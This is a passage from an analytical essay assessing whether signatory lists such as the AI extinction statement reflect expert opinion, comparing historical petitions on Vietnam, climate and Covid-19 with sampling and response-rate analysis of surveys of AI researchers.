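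Readers may have assumed that journalists check their sources. If so, four journalists choosing the same expert would be evidence in the expert's favour, because the journalists would have what Coady calls meta-expertise. The second experiment made that assumption less plausible by replacing the journalists with students writing essays about a Swedish tax policy. The increases were 12 points for separate sources and 11 for a repeated one. In a third experiment, people had to recall the sources before giving their rating, and the increases were 14 and 11 points respectively.

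The fourth experiment first asked people which kind of agreement was more believable. Half chose separate sources, 16 per cent chose a single source and a third saw no difference. Those who chose separate sources later rated the claim 20 points higher with four experts and 14 points higher with one. Yousif and colleagues treat the two increases as equal because the six-point gap was not statistically significant. But this group was only part of the sample, and a gap of that size could easily reflect a real but partial discount for the single source.

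People did discount repetition when the claim was about something anyone could see. In the fifth experiment, the articles reported a bear on a school campus. Four witnesses raised belief by 23 points, while one witness cited four times raised it by only 4 points. Yousif and colleagues concluded that the illusion is strongest for matters that are hard to know, and the danger of extinction from AI is one of them.

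Later studies have found more sensitivity to sources. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues showed people mock social media posts about genetically modified crops, first one on each side and then nine more on one side. After three of the nine, people were about equally confident whether the posts cited different experts or the same one. As they read more, confidence kept rising for those who saw different experts and levelled off for those who saw the same one. The pattern was similar whether the nine posts supported or opposed the crops. Connor Desai and colleagues also summarise an experiment in which only 23 per cent of participants consistently preferred independent agreement.

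None of these experiments used a signatory list, where the problem is probably worse. Participants could at least see the same expert's name in every article. The extinction statement lists signatories' jobs but not who taught them or whose argument convinced them, so even a careful reader has almost no way to adjust for shared sources.

### What the signers are expert in

Ten independent judgements would still be valuable if they came from people who knew the subject. Goldman defines an expert as someone who knows many more truths about a subject than most people do and can use them to answer new questions about it. The extinction statement involves at least three subjects, and an expert in one may not be an expert in the others.

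- **Building AI systems.** What can they do, how fast are they improving, and how well can their designers control them?
- **Forecasting social catastrophe.** If a dangerous system existed, would people use it, contain it or lose control of it, and could humanity recover?
- **Setting priorities.** How much effort should countries devote to this danger rather than to others?

In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because within five years AI would read scans better than they did. Five years later hospitals were still short of radiologists. He has since said that he meant only reading images and that he got the timing wrong. He was right about the direction of the technology, but the future of a profession also depends on patients, hospitals, lawyers and the rest of a radiologist's job. A forecast about a civilisation has to account for far more factors beyond the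 technology.

Professors of machine learning have the strongest claim to expertise in building AI. Their claim to expertise in its dangers is weaker, since the researcher Severin Field found in a 2025 survey that many AI experts didn't know basic safety concepts. Russell, who has worked on the control of AI for years, is in a much better position to judge the dangers than a colleague who has spent those years making image recognition more accurate, but both have the same label on the list.

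Unlike professors, executives at AI companies see systems before release and know how much their companies plan to spend on the next ones, so they are well placed to say how quickly the technology will advance. They have also watched competition push companies to hurry, which matters to any forecast of catastrophe. But they have no special skill in judging priorities, and they have a large financial interest in them.

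Climate scientists are not experts in AI, but some of them understand global disasters. Alan Robock of Rutgers University, who signed the statement, studies how smoke from cities burning after a nuclear war would cool the planet and ruin harvests. He knows a great deal about one of the risks the statement compares with AI. Three other people among the first 50 names had worked on nuclear weapons or disarmament: Martin Hellman, Angela Kane and Christine Parthemore. All four are listed as "other notable figures". They have probably thought harder about how societies could destroy themselves than most of the 29 "AI scientists" among the same 50 names.

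Congressman Ted Lieu, who signed, has a degree in computer science, but that doesn't make him an authority on AI. *What do experts know* gives the example of a student who has taken a chemistry course and knows more chemistry than most people without being an expert. Lieu's view of priorities counts because weighing public priorities is a legislator's job, and voters elected him to do it. But choosing priorities is partly a matter of values, and Condorcet's theorem applies only to questions with a correct answer, so a larger jury won't settle a disagreement about how much future generations matter.

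*Value of independence between experts* argues that groups with a wider range of critical viewpoints are less likely to accept a mistaken hypothesis. For example, an expert on arms control might notice that an AI researcher's scenario requires governments to behave in a way they never have. This benefit comes from people criticising each other's reasoning, but most signers of this mixed list only approved a finished sentence.

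### Nobody has a record of predicting extinctions

Defenders of the statement can reply that this sets an impossible standard. People usually prove they can forecast by making many predictions and checking how many come true. Nobody can build such a record on human extinction, because no one would be alive to check a prediction that came true. Professional forecasters have records on elections and wars, but those are very different events. LeCun and Ng have no proven expertise in unprecedented risks either, so their reassurance deserves as much suspicion as Hinton's alarm.

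The reply is right that no better-qualified panel exists to overrule the signers, but that doesn't make the signers experts. It is more useful to divide the question and ask what the people closest to the technology know about each part.

For example, a reader might think there is a 20 per cent chance that AI will surpass humans at most tasks this century, a 20 per cent chance that its developers would then fail to control it, and a 10 per cent chance that this failure would lead to extinction. Multiplying these gives 0.4 per cent. If people who build AI then persuade the reader that progress is faster and control harder than outsiders realise, the reader might raise the first figure to 60 per cent and the second to 40 per cent. The reader has no reason to defer to them on the last step and leaves it at 10 per cent. The result is 2.4 per cent, six times the original figure, and all of the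 increase comes from matters the builders know at first hand. This is still far below the estimates Hinton and Hendrycks have given, and a reader would need other reasons to go that high.

Even on their own subject, the builders may share a bias, and a bias that most of them share doesn't average out as more of them sign. Goldman warns that a whole research community may exaggerate the strength of its findings to attract funding, and that outsiders will struggle to detect this. He cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the reports funded by non-profit organisations had unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. AI researchers could be biased in either direction, because believing that their work might transform or end the world makes it seem more important, while believing that it is harmless makes it easier to carry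 on.

The people closest to the technology deserve the most weight when they report something specific they can observe, such as how little they understand of a system's inner workings, and less when they predict how governments and armies would respond to a dangerous AI. The one sentence they signed doesn't separate these two kinds of judgement.

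## Signatory lists in other disputes, checked against later evidence

Long before the extinction statement, people used signed lists to show what experts thought about wars, the climate and the economy. In several of these disputes, someone later surveyed the profession, contacted the signers or looked up their publications. These checks vary in quality, but they show how much a list can differ from the opinion of a field.

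### Six thousand professors against the bombing

In January 1967 a group of Boston-area professors placed two full-page advertisements about the Vietnam War in The New York Times. The text was only "Mr. President, stop the bombing", and the signers' names filled the space around it. The organisers, the Ad Hoc Faculty Committee on Vietnam, said in a press release that more than 6,000 faculty members had signed in ten days. The Harvard Crimson reported that the committee's chairman, the philosopher Hilary Putnam, would not describe the signers' position beyond what was in the advertisement.

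The committee's secretary, the biologist Salvador Luria, was less cautious in a letter to a newspaper editor. He objected to an article that described support for the war as widespread among academics, citing the 6,000 names and contrasting the "protesting thousands" with the "vocally approving few".

A later survey made it possible to test this. In 1969 the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education sampled 100,315 people from the staff lists of 303 colleges and universities, and 60 per cent returned a questionnaire (Lipset and Ladd, 1971, *Jewish Academics in the United States*). After weighting, 18 per cent wanted the United States to withdraw from Vietnam immediately, 41 per cent wanted it to reduce its involvement and encourage a coalition government, 33 per cent wanted it to reduce its involvement but still prevent a Communist takeover, and 8 per cent wanted military victory.

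So Luria was right that few professors were hawks, at least by 1969, but a third still wanted to keep the Communists out, which is more than a "few". The comparison is loose because almost three years had passed, the United States had stopped bombing North Vietnam, and the survey didn't ask about bombing.

The number of signatures would have been far too low as an estimate of support. The Carnegie researchers sampled six of every seven names on the staff lists, which implies that the 303 institutions employed about 117,000 people. Six thousand signers would be 5 per cent of that total, and a smaller share of the whole profession. Yet 59 per cent chose one of the two most dovish answers in 1969. Most of the professors who roughly shared the signers' views had never signed.

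They can't all have been indifferent. Armor and colleagues interviewed professors at 17 Boston colleges in the spring of 1966 and found that nearly 80 per cent were highly or very highly interested in the war (*Professors' Attitudes Toward the Vietnam War*, 1967).

Opinion also varied enormously between disciplines. The table uses unweighted figures from the Carnegie survey, which *Faculty Opinion Survey* (1970) printed for 29 fields.

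| Field | Withdraw, or seek a coalition government | Prevent a Communist takeover, or win outright |
|---|---|---|
| Sociology | 85% | 13% |
| English | 78% | 20% |
| Political science | 73% | 23% |
| Physics | 70% | 27% |
| Engineering | 47% | 50% |
| Agriculture | 35% | 62% |

An organiser who asked colleagues in a sociology department would have found them nearly unanimous, while one in a school of agriculture would have found a majority on the other side, and both could have called their signers "professors".

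Critics at the time concentrated on the signers' qualifications. In autumn 1966, Time's *The Petition Game* described an earlier advertisement with 6,000 names, mostly academics and other professionals. Rodger Swearingen, a political scientist, checked every name and concluded that hardly any of the signers knew much about foreign affairs. He also found some names listed twice. His findings were a good reason not to treat the list as expert testimony, but they didn't show that experts disagreed with the advertisement. In 1969, political scientists, who were closer to the subject than most, were more dovish than the average professor.

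A 1972 report from the American Institute of Physics summarised Ladd and Lipset's finding that the most eminent scientists generally held more liberal views than their lesser-known colleagues. An organiser who preferred eminent signers would therefore have unintentionally made scientists look more liberal than they were. The scientific work that made these signers eminent also gave them no special knowledge of Indochina.

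Comparing signature totals can be misleading. More than 250 members of the Harvard faculty signed the 1967 advertisement, but only 68 signed a later open letter to Henry Kissinger against the war. Those totals alone might suggest that opposition to the war at Harvard was collapsing. Two professors wrote the letter after Kissinger left Harvard for the White House, and they meant to offer it to all 780 members of the faculty. Landau reports in *Only 68 Professors Sign Open Letter to Kissinger* that one of the sponsors believed only half the faculty had received it. If so, about 17 per cent of the recipients signed, not 9 per cent.

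### The Oregon Petition

In 1998, the Oregon Institute of Science and Medicine began circulating a petition that urged the US government to reject the Kyoto agreement on greenhouse gases and denied that these gases were disrupting the climate. The petition became one of the best-known pieces of evidence cited for the claim that scientists disagreed about global warming.

According to EBSCO's *Oregon Institute of Science and Medicine (OISM)*, the organisers claimed 31,072 signers as of 2020. Of these, 9,021 had doctorates, 6,961 had master's degrees in science and 2,240 were medical doctors or vets. The other 12,850 (41 per cent) had none of these qualifications. PolitiFact pointed out that a veterinary degree was enough to qualify someone as a "scientist" for the petition.

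Scientific American took a random sample of 30 petition signers who claimed a doctorate in climate science. Snopes' *30000 scientists reject climate change* reports that the magazine could identify 26 of them. Eleven still agreed with the petition, but only one of these was an active climate researcher. Six said they would not sign it again, according to PolitiFact. The other nine gave neither answer.

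Eleven out of 26 is 42 per cent, but the sample is so small that the true figure could easily have been anywhere from about 25 to 60 per cent. The check also dates from 2001, according to Snopes, or 2006, according to PolitiFact, and the organisers say most people now on the list signed or re-signed after October 2007. The later signers may have been more committed. Even so, the sample came from the part of the list with the best claim to expertise, and it included hardly any working climate researchers.

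Surveys of climate scientists contradicted the impression the petition gave. *Simple Messages Help Set the Record Straight about Scientific Agreement* reports that these surveys and reviews of published research both put agreement on human-caused climate change at about 97 per cent. In a 2013 survey, only 22 per cent of American adults guessed that agreement was above 80 per cent.

Thirty thousand signatures are compatible with 97 per cent agreement. If 3 per cent of a million people with science degrees doubted that humans were changing the climate, 30,000 people could sign. Scholars and Rogues, a blog, compared the petition with the number of science degrees awarded, the number of working scientists and the membership of several scientific societies, and the signers were a small percentage by every measure. The list was long because the petition defined scientists loosely, which also made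 its length almost meaningless as evidence of scientific opinion.

### Using signatures as data on climate opinion

In 2010 William Anderegg and three colleagues published a paper in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences that used signatory lists to measure opinion. The climate scientists Gavin Schmidt and Eric Steig (2010) discussed the paper on their blog and thought such indirect methods were hard to avoid, because so few scientists answer surveys.

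Anderegg and colleagues sorted 1,372 researchers into two groups. The "convinced" had helped write the scientific volume of the 2007 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, or had signed at least one of four public statements. The "unconvinced" had signed declarations that disputed the IPCC's findings or opposed action on emissions. Among the researchers who had published most on climate, 97 to 98 per cent were convinced. Cook (2010) called this strikingly consistent with a 2009 survey, in which more than 97 per cent of actively publishing climate scientists said that humans were significantly changing global temperatures.

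There are good reasons to object to how both groups were sorted. The IPCC authors counted as convinced, though they hadn't signed a statement of personal belief. James Prall, a co-author of the paper, defended this in *Links to source documents*, arguing that they had debated every objection before agreeing on the wording. But an author who lost one of those debates would still count as convinced. Prall's *Skeptical Authors on Climate Science* covers people who doubted the science "and/or" saw no need for immediate cuts in emissions, so someone who accepted human-caused warming but thought the cuts too expensive could have been counted as unconvinced.

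The researchers answered their critics on RealClimate, the same blog. Only three of the 1,372 people were in both groups, and two of the three had added themselves to a statement they didn't support. About 35 per cent of the signers in each group had also signed another statement on the same side. This is good evidence that the signers formed two distinct camps, but it doesn't show that researchers who had signed nothing would divide in the same proportions.

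Even with a large bias in the sample, though, most researchers would still be convinced. A split of 97.5 to 2.5 is odds of 39 to 1. If convinced researchers were five times as likely as unconvinced ones to end up in the data, the true odds would be 39 / 5, or about 8 to 1, which is 89 per cent. If they were ten times as likely, the figure would still be 80 per cent. This calculation is impossible for a list from one side of a dispute, because the list doesn't count the other side.

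### Two declarations about Covid-19

In October 2020 three professors from Harvard, Oxford and Stanford published *The Great Barrington Declaration*, which opposed lockdowns and called for "focused protection" of the people most at risk from Covid-19. Lenzer counted almost 6,300 medical practitioners and public health scientists among its signers after two days in *Covid-19*, a BMJ news report. Other scientists replied in The Lancet with the John Snow Memorandum, arguing that it might be impossible to shield the vulnerable while the virus spread among everyone else.

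Supporters of the memorandum often dismissed the declaration as a fringe view. To test this, John Ioannidis, an epidemiologist at Stanford, compared the two groups of signers in *Citation impact and social media visibility* (2022). He looked for them in databases of highly cited scientists, which cover roughly the top 2 per cent of each field, and counted their followers on Twitter.

| | Great Barrington Declaration | John Snow Memorandum |
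|---|---|---|
| Signatures by April 2021 | 13,796 medical and public health scientists, 41,895 medical practitioners, 764,172 other citizens | 3,600 |
| Names of scientists made public | 443 | 3,600 |
| Original signers | 47 | 34 |
| Original signers who were highly cited | 21 (45%) | 15 (44%) |
| Highly cited people in a small sample of other signers | 3 of 26 | 2 of 27 |
| Original signers with a Twitter account | 19 | 34 |
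| Original signers with over 50,000 followers | 3 | 10 |

Ioannidis concluded that both documents had many very influential supporters, and that the memorandum's advantage on Twitter may have made it seem like the dominant view.

The surgeon and blogger David Gorski, who writes as Orac, harshly criticized Ioannidis for using the "Kardashian index", which compares a scientist's Twitter following with the following one would expect from their citations. Orac (2022) pointed out in *John Ioannidis vs the science Kardashian* that the index was a satire on scientists' obsession with citation counts. In an earlier post, *Science Kardashians versus the Great Barrington Declaration*, he accused Ioannidis of using it as a weapon against the memorandum's signers. He also called Ioannidis a booster of the declaration. Ioannidis stated that he had signed neither document and had friends who had signed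 each.

The complaint about the index is fair, but it doesn't affect the citation figures. Those figures are weak evidence of wider opinion because the organisers chose the original signers. The presence of 21 highly cited people among the declaration's 47 original signers shows that its organisers could recruit eminent scientists, which refutes the charge that no serious scientist agreed with them. It doesn't show how many others agreed. The databases contain at least 100,000 scientists, and only 36 of them, fewer than one in 2,500, were original signers of either document. Ioannidis acknowledged that the vast majority of the most influential scientists had signed neither. In *Scientific petitions and open letters in the covid-19 era* (2020), he had already argued against settling scientific questions by counting signatures.

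*Probing academic consensus on COVID-19 mitigation* (Fanelli, 2020) reports a small survey of people who hadn't volunteered for either side. It invited 1,755 authors of papers related to Covid-19 policy to rate their support for focused protection on a five-point scale from "none" to "fully". Answers clustered at "none" and "partially". Few people fully endorsed the declaration, but at least as many partly agreed with it as rejected it entirely.

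Only 97 people (5.5 per cent) answered, so the survey is weak evidence about the balance of opinion. They could also see the running results before voting. One person tried to rig the outcome by voting "none" 15 times, which failed because Fanelli counted only each person's last vote. Fanelli warned against concluding that scientists in general disagreed about Covid-19 policy.

The survey is still useful because it let researchers say that they partly agreed with the declaration, a view that had no list to sign. "Partially" was one of the two most common answers, which a reader would not have guessed from the signature counts or from Twitter. The counts, 13,796 scientists on one side and 3,600 names on the other, suggested that focused protection was winning by almost four to one, while scientists' posts on Twitter might have suggested that hardly anyone supported it.

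### Economists who keep signing

Hedengren, Klein and Milton (2010), in *Economist Petitions*, collected 35 American petitions by economists from 1994 to 2009. They classified 15 as increasing economic liberty, 13 as reducing it and seven as neither. The petitions had 10,792 signatures from 6,030 people. Their most striking finding was that people rarely signed both petitions to increase liberty and petitions to reduce it, and almost all the active signers heavily favored one kind or the other.

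The petitions had an average of 308 signatures each, almost exactly the number of AI scientists on the extinction statement by October 2024. Two organised camps in a profession can apparently both keep producing lists of economists year after year, so a reader who sees only one list learns little about which camp is larger.

Frequent signers don't necessarily sign everything their camp produces. David Henderson, one of the most frequent signers of pro-liberty petitions, wrote on Econlib that he had refused a fair number. He wouldn't sign a petition if he disagreed with an important statement in it or found the statement misleading, even when he favoured the conclusion. He turned down a petition against a Californian oil tax, for example, although he opposed the tax. His signature is therefore more informative than Schneier's on the extinction statement, but his absence from a petition doesn't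 necessarily mean that he disagrees with its conclusion.

Petitions show economists at their most divided and most certain, because signing one means endorsing a finished position. Klein, Davis and Hedengren (2013), in *Economics Professors' Voting, Policy Views, Favorite Economists, and Frequent Lack of Consensus*, surveyed economics professors about 17 policy issues and received 299 responses. They often found no consensus. Hundreds of economists could have signed a petition on one of the issues without consensus, and it still would not have represented the view of the profession.

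### Counting only the Steves

The National Center for Science Education started Project Steve in 2003 as a joke about lists of scientists who doubted evolution. Only Steves and Stephanies may sign the project's statement in support of evolution, which had more than 1,000 names by 2008.

The joke contains a rough way to estimate a larger number. The organisers reckoned that about 1 per cent of Americans had a qualifying name. If scientists are similar, and Steves are no keener on evolution than anyone else, then 1,000 Steves correspond to

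1,000 / 0.01 = 100,000

scientists who would have signed if the organisers had invited everyone with the same energy. A list of 1,000 scientists with any first name should contain only about ten Steves. That is the number to set against Project Steve's 1,000.

The calculation estimates how many people would sign, not what share of scientists agree. To estimate that share, somebody would have to find all the Steves in the field, including those who hadn't signed. In a field of 20,000 there would be about 200, few enough to contact individually. If 120 agreed with a statement, 50 disagreed and 30 never replied, between 60 and 75 per cent of the Steves would agree, whatever those 30 thought.

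First names would be a poor way to sample AI researchers, because many come from countries where the name Steve is rare. Birthdays would work better. People born in the first four days of March make up about 1 per cent of a field, and there is no obvious reason they would be more worried about extinction than their colleagues.

### Which lists matched their field

In these disputes, longer lists were not more accurate. The two longest, the Oregon Petition and the Great Barrington Declaration, both gave a misleading impression of expert opinion. The climate study whose results matched a survey covered only 1,372 people.

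Unlike the Oregon Petition, that study included people from both sides and ranked them by their work on the question in dispute. A veterinarian could add to the Oregon total but would not have changed the result among the most active climate researchers. In the Vietnam figures, sociology and agriculture were 50 percentage points apart, so the choice of field matters even when everyone on a list is a professor.

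But even lists from both sides can leave out the people in between, as the Covid-19 declarations did. Two opposing lists can represent a field well if most of its members belong to one camp or the other. It took a survey to find out whether this was so for climate science or Covid-19, and after a good survey nobody needs the lists to estimate opinion.

These cases can't give a general success rate for signatory lists, because people check lists that are already controversial and most of the comparisons here have serious gaps. For example, the advertisement against the bombing may have matched professors' views in 1967 much less closely than their views in 1969.

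### How AI differs

The extinction statement's signers have more relevant expertise than those of the Oregon Petition, to which sceptics sometimes compare it. Of the 11 signers who told Scientific American they still agreed with the petition, one was an active climate researcher, whereas the extinction statement was signed by several of the people who invented modern AI. Neither list records how many experts were asked to sign, so neither shows what most of the field thinks.

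In the climate dispute, readers could also ask whether the Oregon signers were typical of climate scientists and, separately, use temperature records and decades of published research to judge whether they were right about the climate. No comparable evidence exists for extinction from AI. Researchers can test what current systems do, but they disagree about what the results imply for much more capable ones. Even if a perfect survey showed that the signers of AI statements were typical of AI researchers, the whole field could still be wrong.

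This also makes it hard to copy the method that worked for climate. Anderegg and colleagues could rank people by their publications on climate because studying the climate is a good way to learn whether humans are changing it. Ranking AI researchers by citations would put Hinton and Bengio near the top, but mostly for work on making neural networks learn. Ranking them by publications on extinction risk would favour people who already thought the risk worth studying, because someone who found the idea silly would probably never write a paper about it.

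How much weight the signers' eminence deserves therefore depends on which earlier case it resembles. In climate science, the most active researchers knew things that the average science graduate did not, so their greater agreement was informative. In the Vietnam surveys, eminent scientists also differed from their colleagues, but for reasons that had little to do with knowledge of Vietnam. Hinton's eminence probably falls between the two, since his expertise covers only part of the question.

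One of the checks used in earlier disputes could easily be repeated for the extinction statement. Someone could email a random 30 of the 310 AI scientists who signed it, ask what they had meant by signing and whether they would sign again, and publish the answers. If 27 of the 30 would sign again, the figure for all 310 would probably lie between about 74 and 97 per cent. This would take a few days and replace guesses about the signers' present views with evidence. AI has changed so much since May 2023 that some of them may now find the statement too alarming, and others far too mild.

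## How surveys of AI researchers choose and reach people

Finding out what the field thinks requires asking people who never signed the statement, including those who consider it nonsense, as surveys do. Researchers choose whom to invite from a list called a sampling frame, so they know how many people they asked and how many didn't answer.

Unlike a petition, a survey also counts the people who say no. Everyone gets the question privately and at about the same time, so nobody says yes because a famous colleague already has.

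### How AI Impacts reached 2,778 authors

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the October 2023 round, which was the largest survey of AI researchers at the time.

The survey team set out to survey everyone who had published in 2022 at one of five leading AI conferences or in the Journal of Machine Learning Research. They collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. Emails to 1,607 of these addresses failed, which left 18,459.

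The team first tested whether payment raised the response rate. It offered $50, or an equal donation to charity, to 5 per cent of the addresses and nothing to another 5 per cent. Those offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. It also announced the survey in advance and sent at least four reminders.

The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so someone who finds talk of extinction silly could not tell from that phrase that the survey would ask about it. They could still have guessed, because the invitation linked to earlier surveys and gave some of the team's names and affiliations.

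Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 492 answered nothing. The other 2,778, or 15 per cent of the working addresses, answered at least one question.

To keep the survey to about 16 minutes, the software gave each person a random selection of the questions. For example, the question about extinction had three versions, and each respondent got one. A single version got only a few hundred answers because the other respondents never saw it, though critics have sometimes concluded that those people refused to answer. Since chance decided who saw each version, the smaller group should resemble the larger one.

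The sampling frame excluded researchers who published nothing in 2022 or whose companies keep their work secret. The previous round, in 2022, covered only two of the six venues. Authors from the four new venues held similar opinions to those from the original two, so adding a seventh of the same kind would probably change little. But Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey still left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. Researchers who publish there might well have answered differently.

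### The wider net from University College London

O'Donovan and colleagues, at University College London (UCL), drew on a much wider pool of researchers for their survey in the summer of 2024. They searched four AI-related categories on arXiv for papers submitted between January 2020 and February 2024. They found 43,325 papers by 165,226 authors and emailed 99,516 of these authors, chosen at random. They offered no payment and kept the survey open for a month.

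In that time 7,595 people started the survey and 5,318 finished it. The team analysed only completed surveys from people who had clicked "yes" on a consent form, which left 4,260.

Three-quarters of the respondents said their job mostly involved AI, and 32 said it didn't involve AI at all. The survey and the AI Impacts invitation were in English only, although many AI researchers work mainly in other languages.

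O'Donovan and colleagues chose people at random from a defined list, which is more rigorous than the "purposive, convenience sampling" they say they used. A convenience sample is made up of whoever is easy to reach. Their sample became more like this because 92 per cent of the people they chose didn't start the survey.

### Was the response rate 7.6 or 4 per cent?

Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, defended them in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. She compared her response rate of 15 per cent with 4 per cent for the UCL survey. O'Donovan and colleagues, who ran the UCL survey, give its rate as 7.6 per cent.

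Both figures for the UCL survey are correct, because they count different people:

7,595 started / 99,516 invited = 7.6 per cent

4,260 analysed / 99,516 invited = 4.3 per cent

The higher figure follows a published standard called Response Rate 6, which counts partly completed surveys as responses. This can raise the response rate considerably. *Sample characteristics*, a methods page for a survey of experts in five countries, reports 96 complete and 102 partial interviews out of 622 cases. The response rate is 31.8 per cent under the standard but would be 15.4 per cent if only complete interviews counted.

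To compare the two AI surveys fairly, a reader has to count the same stage in each.

| | AI Impacts, 2023 | UCL, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | About 21,800 authors from six venues | 165,226 authors on arXiv |
| Invited | 18,459 working addresses | 99,516 addresses |
| Payment | $50 | None |
| Reminders | At least four | Two |
| Opened or started | 3,270 (17.7%) | 7,595 (7.6%) |
| Finished | About 2,650 (14.4%) | 5,318 (5.3%) |
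| Analysed | 2,778 (15.0%) | 4,260 (4.3%) |

AI Impacts' response rate was between two and three and a half times the UCL team's, depending on the row. Part of the gap comes from the denominators, because AI Impacts left out addresses that failed and the UCL team doesn't say how many of its emails bounced. If 8 per cent bounced, as with AI Impacts, the UCL rates would rise only to 8.3 per cent for people who started the survey and 4.7 per cent for those analysed.

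Grace also complained that the UCL team had excluded a fifth of its completed surveys and reported no effort to reduce or measure non-response bias, the error that arises when people who don't answer differ in opinion from those who do. The consent form seems to explain the exclusions. The second complaint still applies to the March 2026 paper, which says only that "some self-selection bias" is likely.

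O'Donovan and colleagues argued that the AI Impacts survey treated researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future, and that asking for the probability of extinction left no room for people who see the risks of AI in other terms. They also pointed out that the organisation behind it focuses on existential risk. These objections are mostly to the questions, while Grace's are about who answered them. A survey can have good questions and an unrepresentative sample, or the reverse. AI Impacts clearly did more to reach people who weren't already interested.

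### Is 15 per cent a low response rate?

A low response rate is fairly normal for a large survey of busy people. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 online surveys in which the median response rate was 26 per cent, and the expected rate was about 10 per cent for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. They and the UCL team also describe several other surveys of AI researchers.

| Survey | People it aimed at | Answers | Rate |
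|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 2,652 authors at two machine learning conferences | 524 | 20% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | Half of the authors at the same two conferences | 738 | 17% |
| Michael and colleagues, 2022 | 6,323 researchers in computational linguistics | 327 | 5% |
| Bao and colleagues, published 2025 | Corresponding authors of AI papers | 2,352 | 8% |

Respected opinion polls have lower response rates than they seem to. In August 2024, 91 per cent of the American panel members the Pew Research Center asked to take a survey responded. But many people had refused to join the panel or had since left it, and counting them brought the rate down to 3 per cent. Pew can check its panel against the census, which records how many Americans are old, rural or without a degree. There is no comparable census of AI researchers to check a survey against.

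With 2,778 randomly chosen people, chance alone would rarely move a result by more than two percentage points. A survey ten times the size would reduce that error further, but it wouldn't correct the error that arises if the people who answer are unusual.

### Two people who didn't answer

In 2023, AI Impacts invited Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, to take its survey. He read the questions and declined. He told Scientific American that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some asked people to assume that someone would eventually build a machine able to outperform humans at every task.

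Mitchell also got an invitation but ignored it, because she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspected that such surveys attract junior people who get less email, and people who are keen to be heard.

Only Dietterich's refusal had to do with his opinion of the subject. If many people refused for the same reason, the survey would overstate concern about extinction. Mitchell's reason would apply to a survey on any subject, so it matters only if busy, senior people hold different views from their juniors. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69 per cent as likely to respond as the average person invited, but those who responded were about as worried as the other respondents.

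Researchers who answer a survey don't necessarily approve of it. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, later regretted answering one because he thought it encouraged baseless speculation.

Earlier surveys had shown signs of the same problem. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom in which experts on the theory of AI were more likely both to respond and to worry about AI's effects.

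### The worst case

Suppose 15 per cent of a field answers a survey, and half of those who answer hold some view. Those respondents make up 7.5 per cent of the field. If none of the 85 per cent who did not answer holds the view, the true share is 7.5 per cent, and if all of them do, it is 92.5 per cent.

In general, if *r* is the response rate and *p* is the share of respondents who hold the view, the true share lies between

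*r* × *p* and *r* × *p* + (1 − *r*)

The gap between the two limits is 1 − *r*, however many people answered. For the 4,260 people in the UCL analysis, the gap is almost 96 percentage points.

These limits are valid, but the true share could equal one of them only by an extraordinary coincidence. For it to be 7.5 per cent in the AI Impacts frame, all of the roughly 15,700 researchers who didn't answer would have to reject the view. The response rate would then be 100 per cent among people who held the view and about 8 per cent among everyone else. A vague email couldn't produce that gap, since most people who received it didn't know which view was at stake. Some didn't answer because they were on holiday or, like Mitchell, had too much email.

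It is more useful to ask how much likelier people with the view were to answer. If they were *k* times as likely, then

true odds = odds among respondents / *k*

The next table applies this to an invented result of 50 per cent and a real result of 58 per cent. The real figure is the share of respondents in the AI Impacts survey who gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction.

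| How likely holders of the view were to answer, compared with others (*k*) | True share if 50% of respondents hold it | True share if 58% of respondents hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Half as likely | 67% | 73% |
| Equally likely | 50% | 58% |
| 1.4 times as likely | 42% | 50% |
| Twice as likely | 33% | 41% |
| Five times as likely | 17% | 22% |

The claim that a large minority of these researchers see a real danger can hold even if the responses are heavily biased, but the claim that a majority do is less secure, because it fails if worried researchers were about 1.4 times as likely to answer as the rest.

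### What Grace's checks rule out

AI Impacts can't measure *k* directly, because nobody knows the opinions of the people who didn't answer. Grace's checks limit it indirectly.

She first looked at people who gave up partway. If the questions about extinction had offended sceptics, many of them should have stopped there. But 95 per cent of the people who answered anything finished the survey, and on average 96 per cent of those who saw a question answered it, which rules out sceptics having quit in large numbers. Even if the missing people were the least worried, the median estimate of the risk would stay at 5 per cent.

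The 492 people who looked at the survey and left are a bigger gap. If they all left because they thought the danger negligible, counting them as respondents would lower the 58 per cent to 49. That assumption is surely too pessimistic, because they could see at most three pages without answering, and only the third mentioned extinction.

Grace and colleagues also looked up public information about random samples of 369 people who had answered and 589 who hadn't. People in industry were 61 per cent as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66 per cent as common. People in Asia were somewhat less likely than average to answer. The median estimate of the risk was the same in industry as in universities, so the shortage of industry researchers probably had little effect on the result. Respondents who had studied in Asia were more worried than others, so more of them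 would have raised the survey's estimates.

This comparison suggests that respondents are representative by employer and country. It is weaker evidence that their opinions are representative, because two researchers of the same age in the same department can disagree completely about extinction, and their public profiles won't show which of them ignores emails about it.

The best check on whether the survey mainly drew people who wanted to warn about AI is to look at respondents who had hardly thought about the matter. AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impact of machines smarter than humans. Among those who answered "a little" or "very little", the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster was 5 per cent, the same as for the whole group. People who have thought so little about a danger are unlikely to have spent a quarter of an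 hour on a survey to warn others about it. Only 10.3 per cent of respondents called the subject a particular interest. If all of them were among the 58 per cent, the figure for the remaining respondents would still be 53 per cent.

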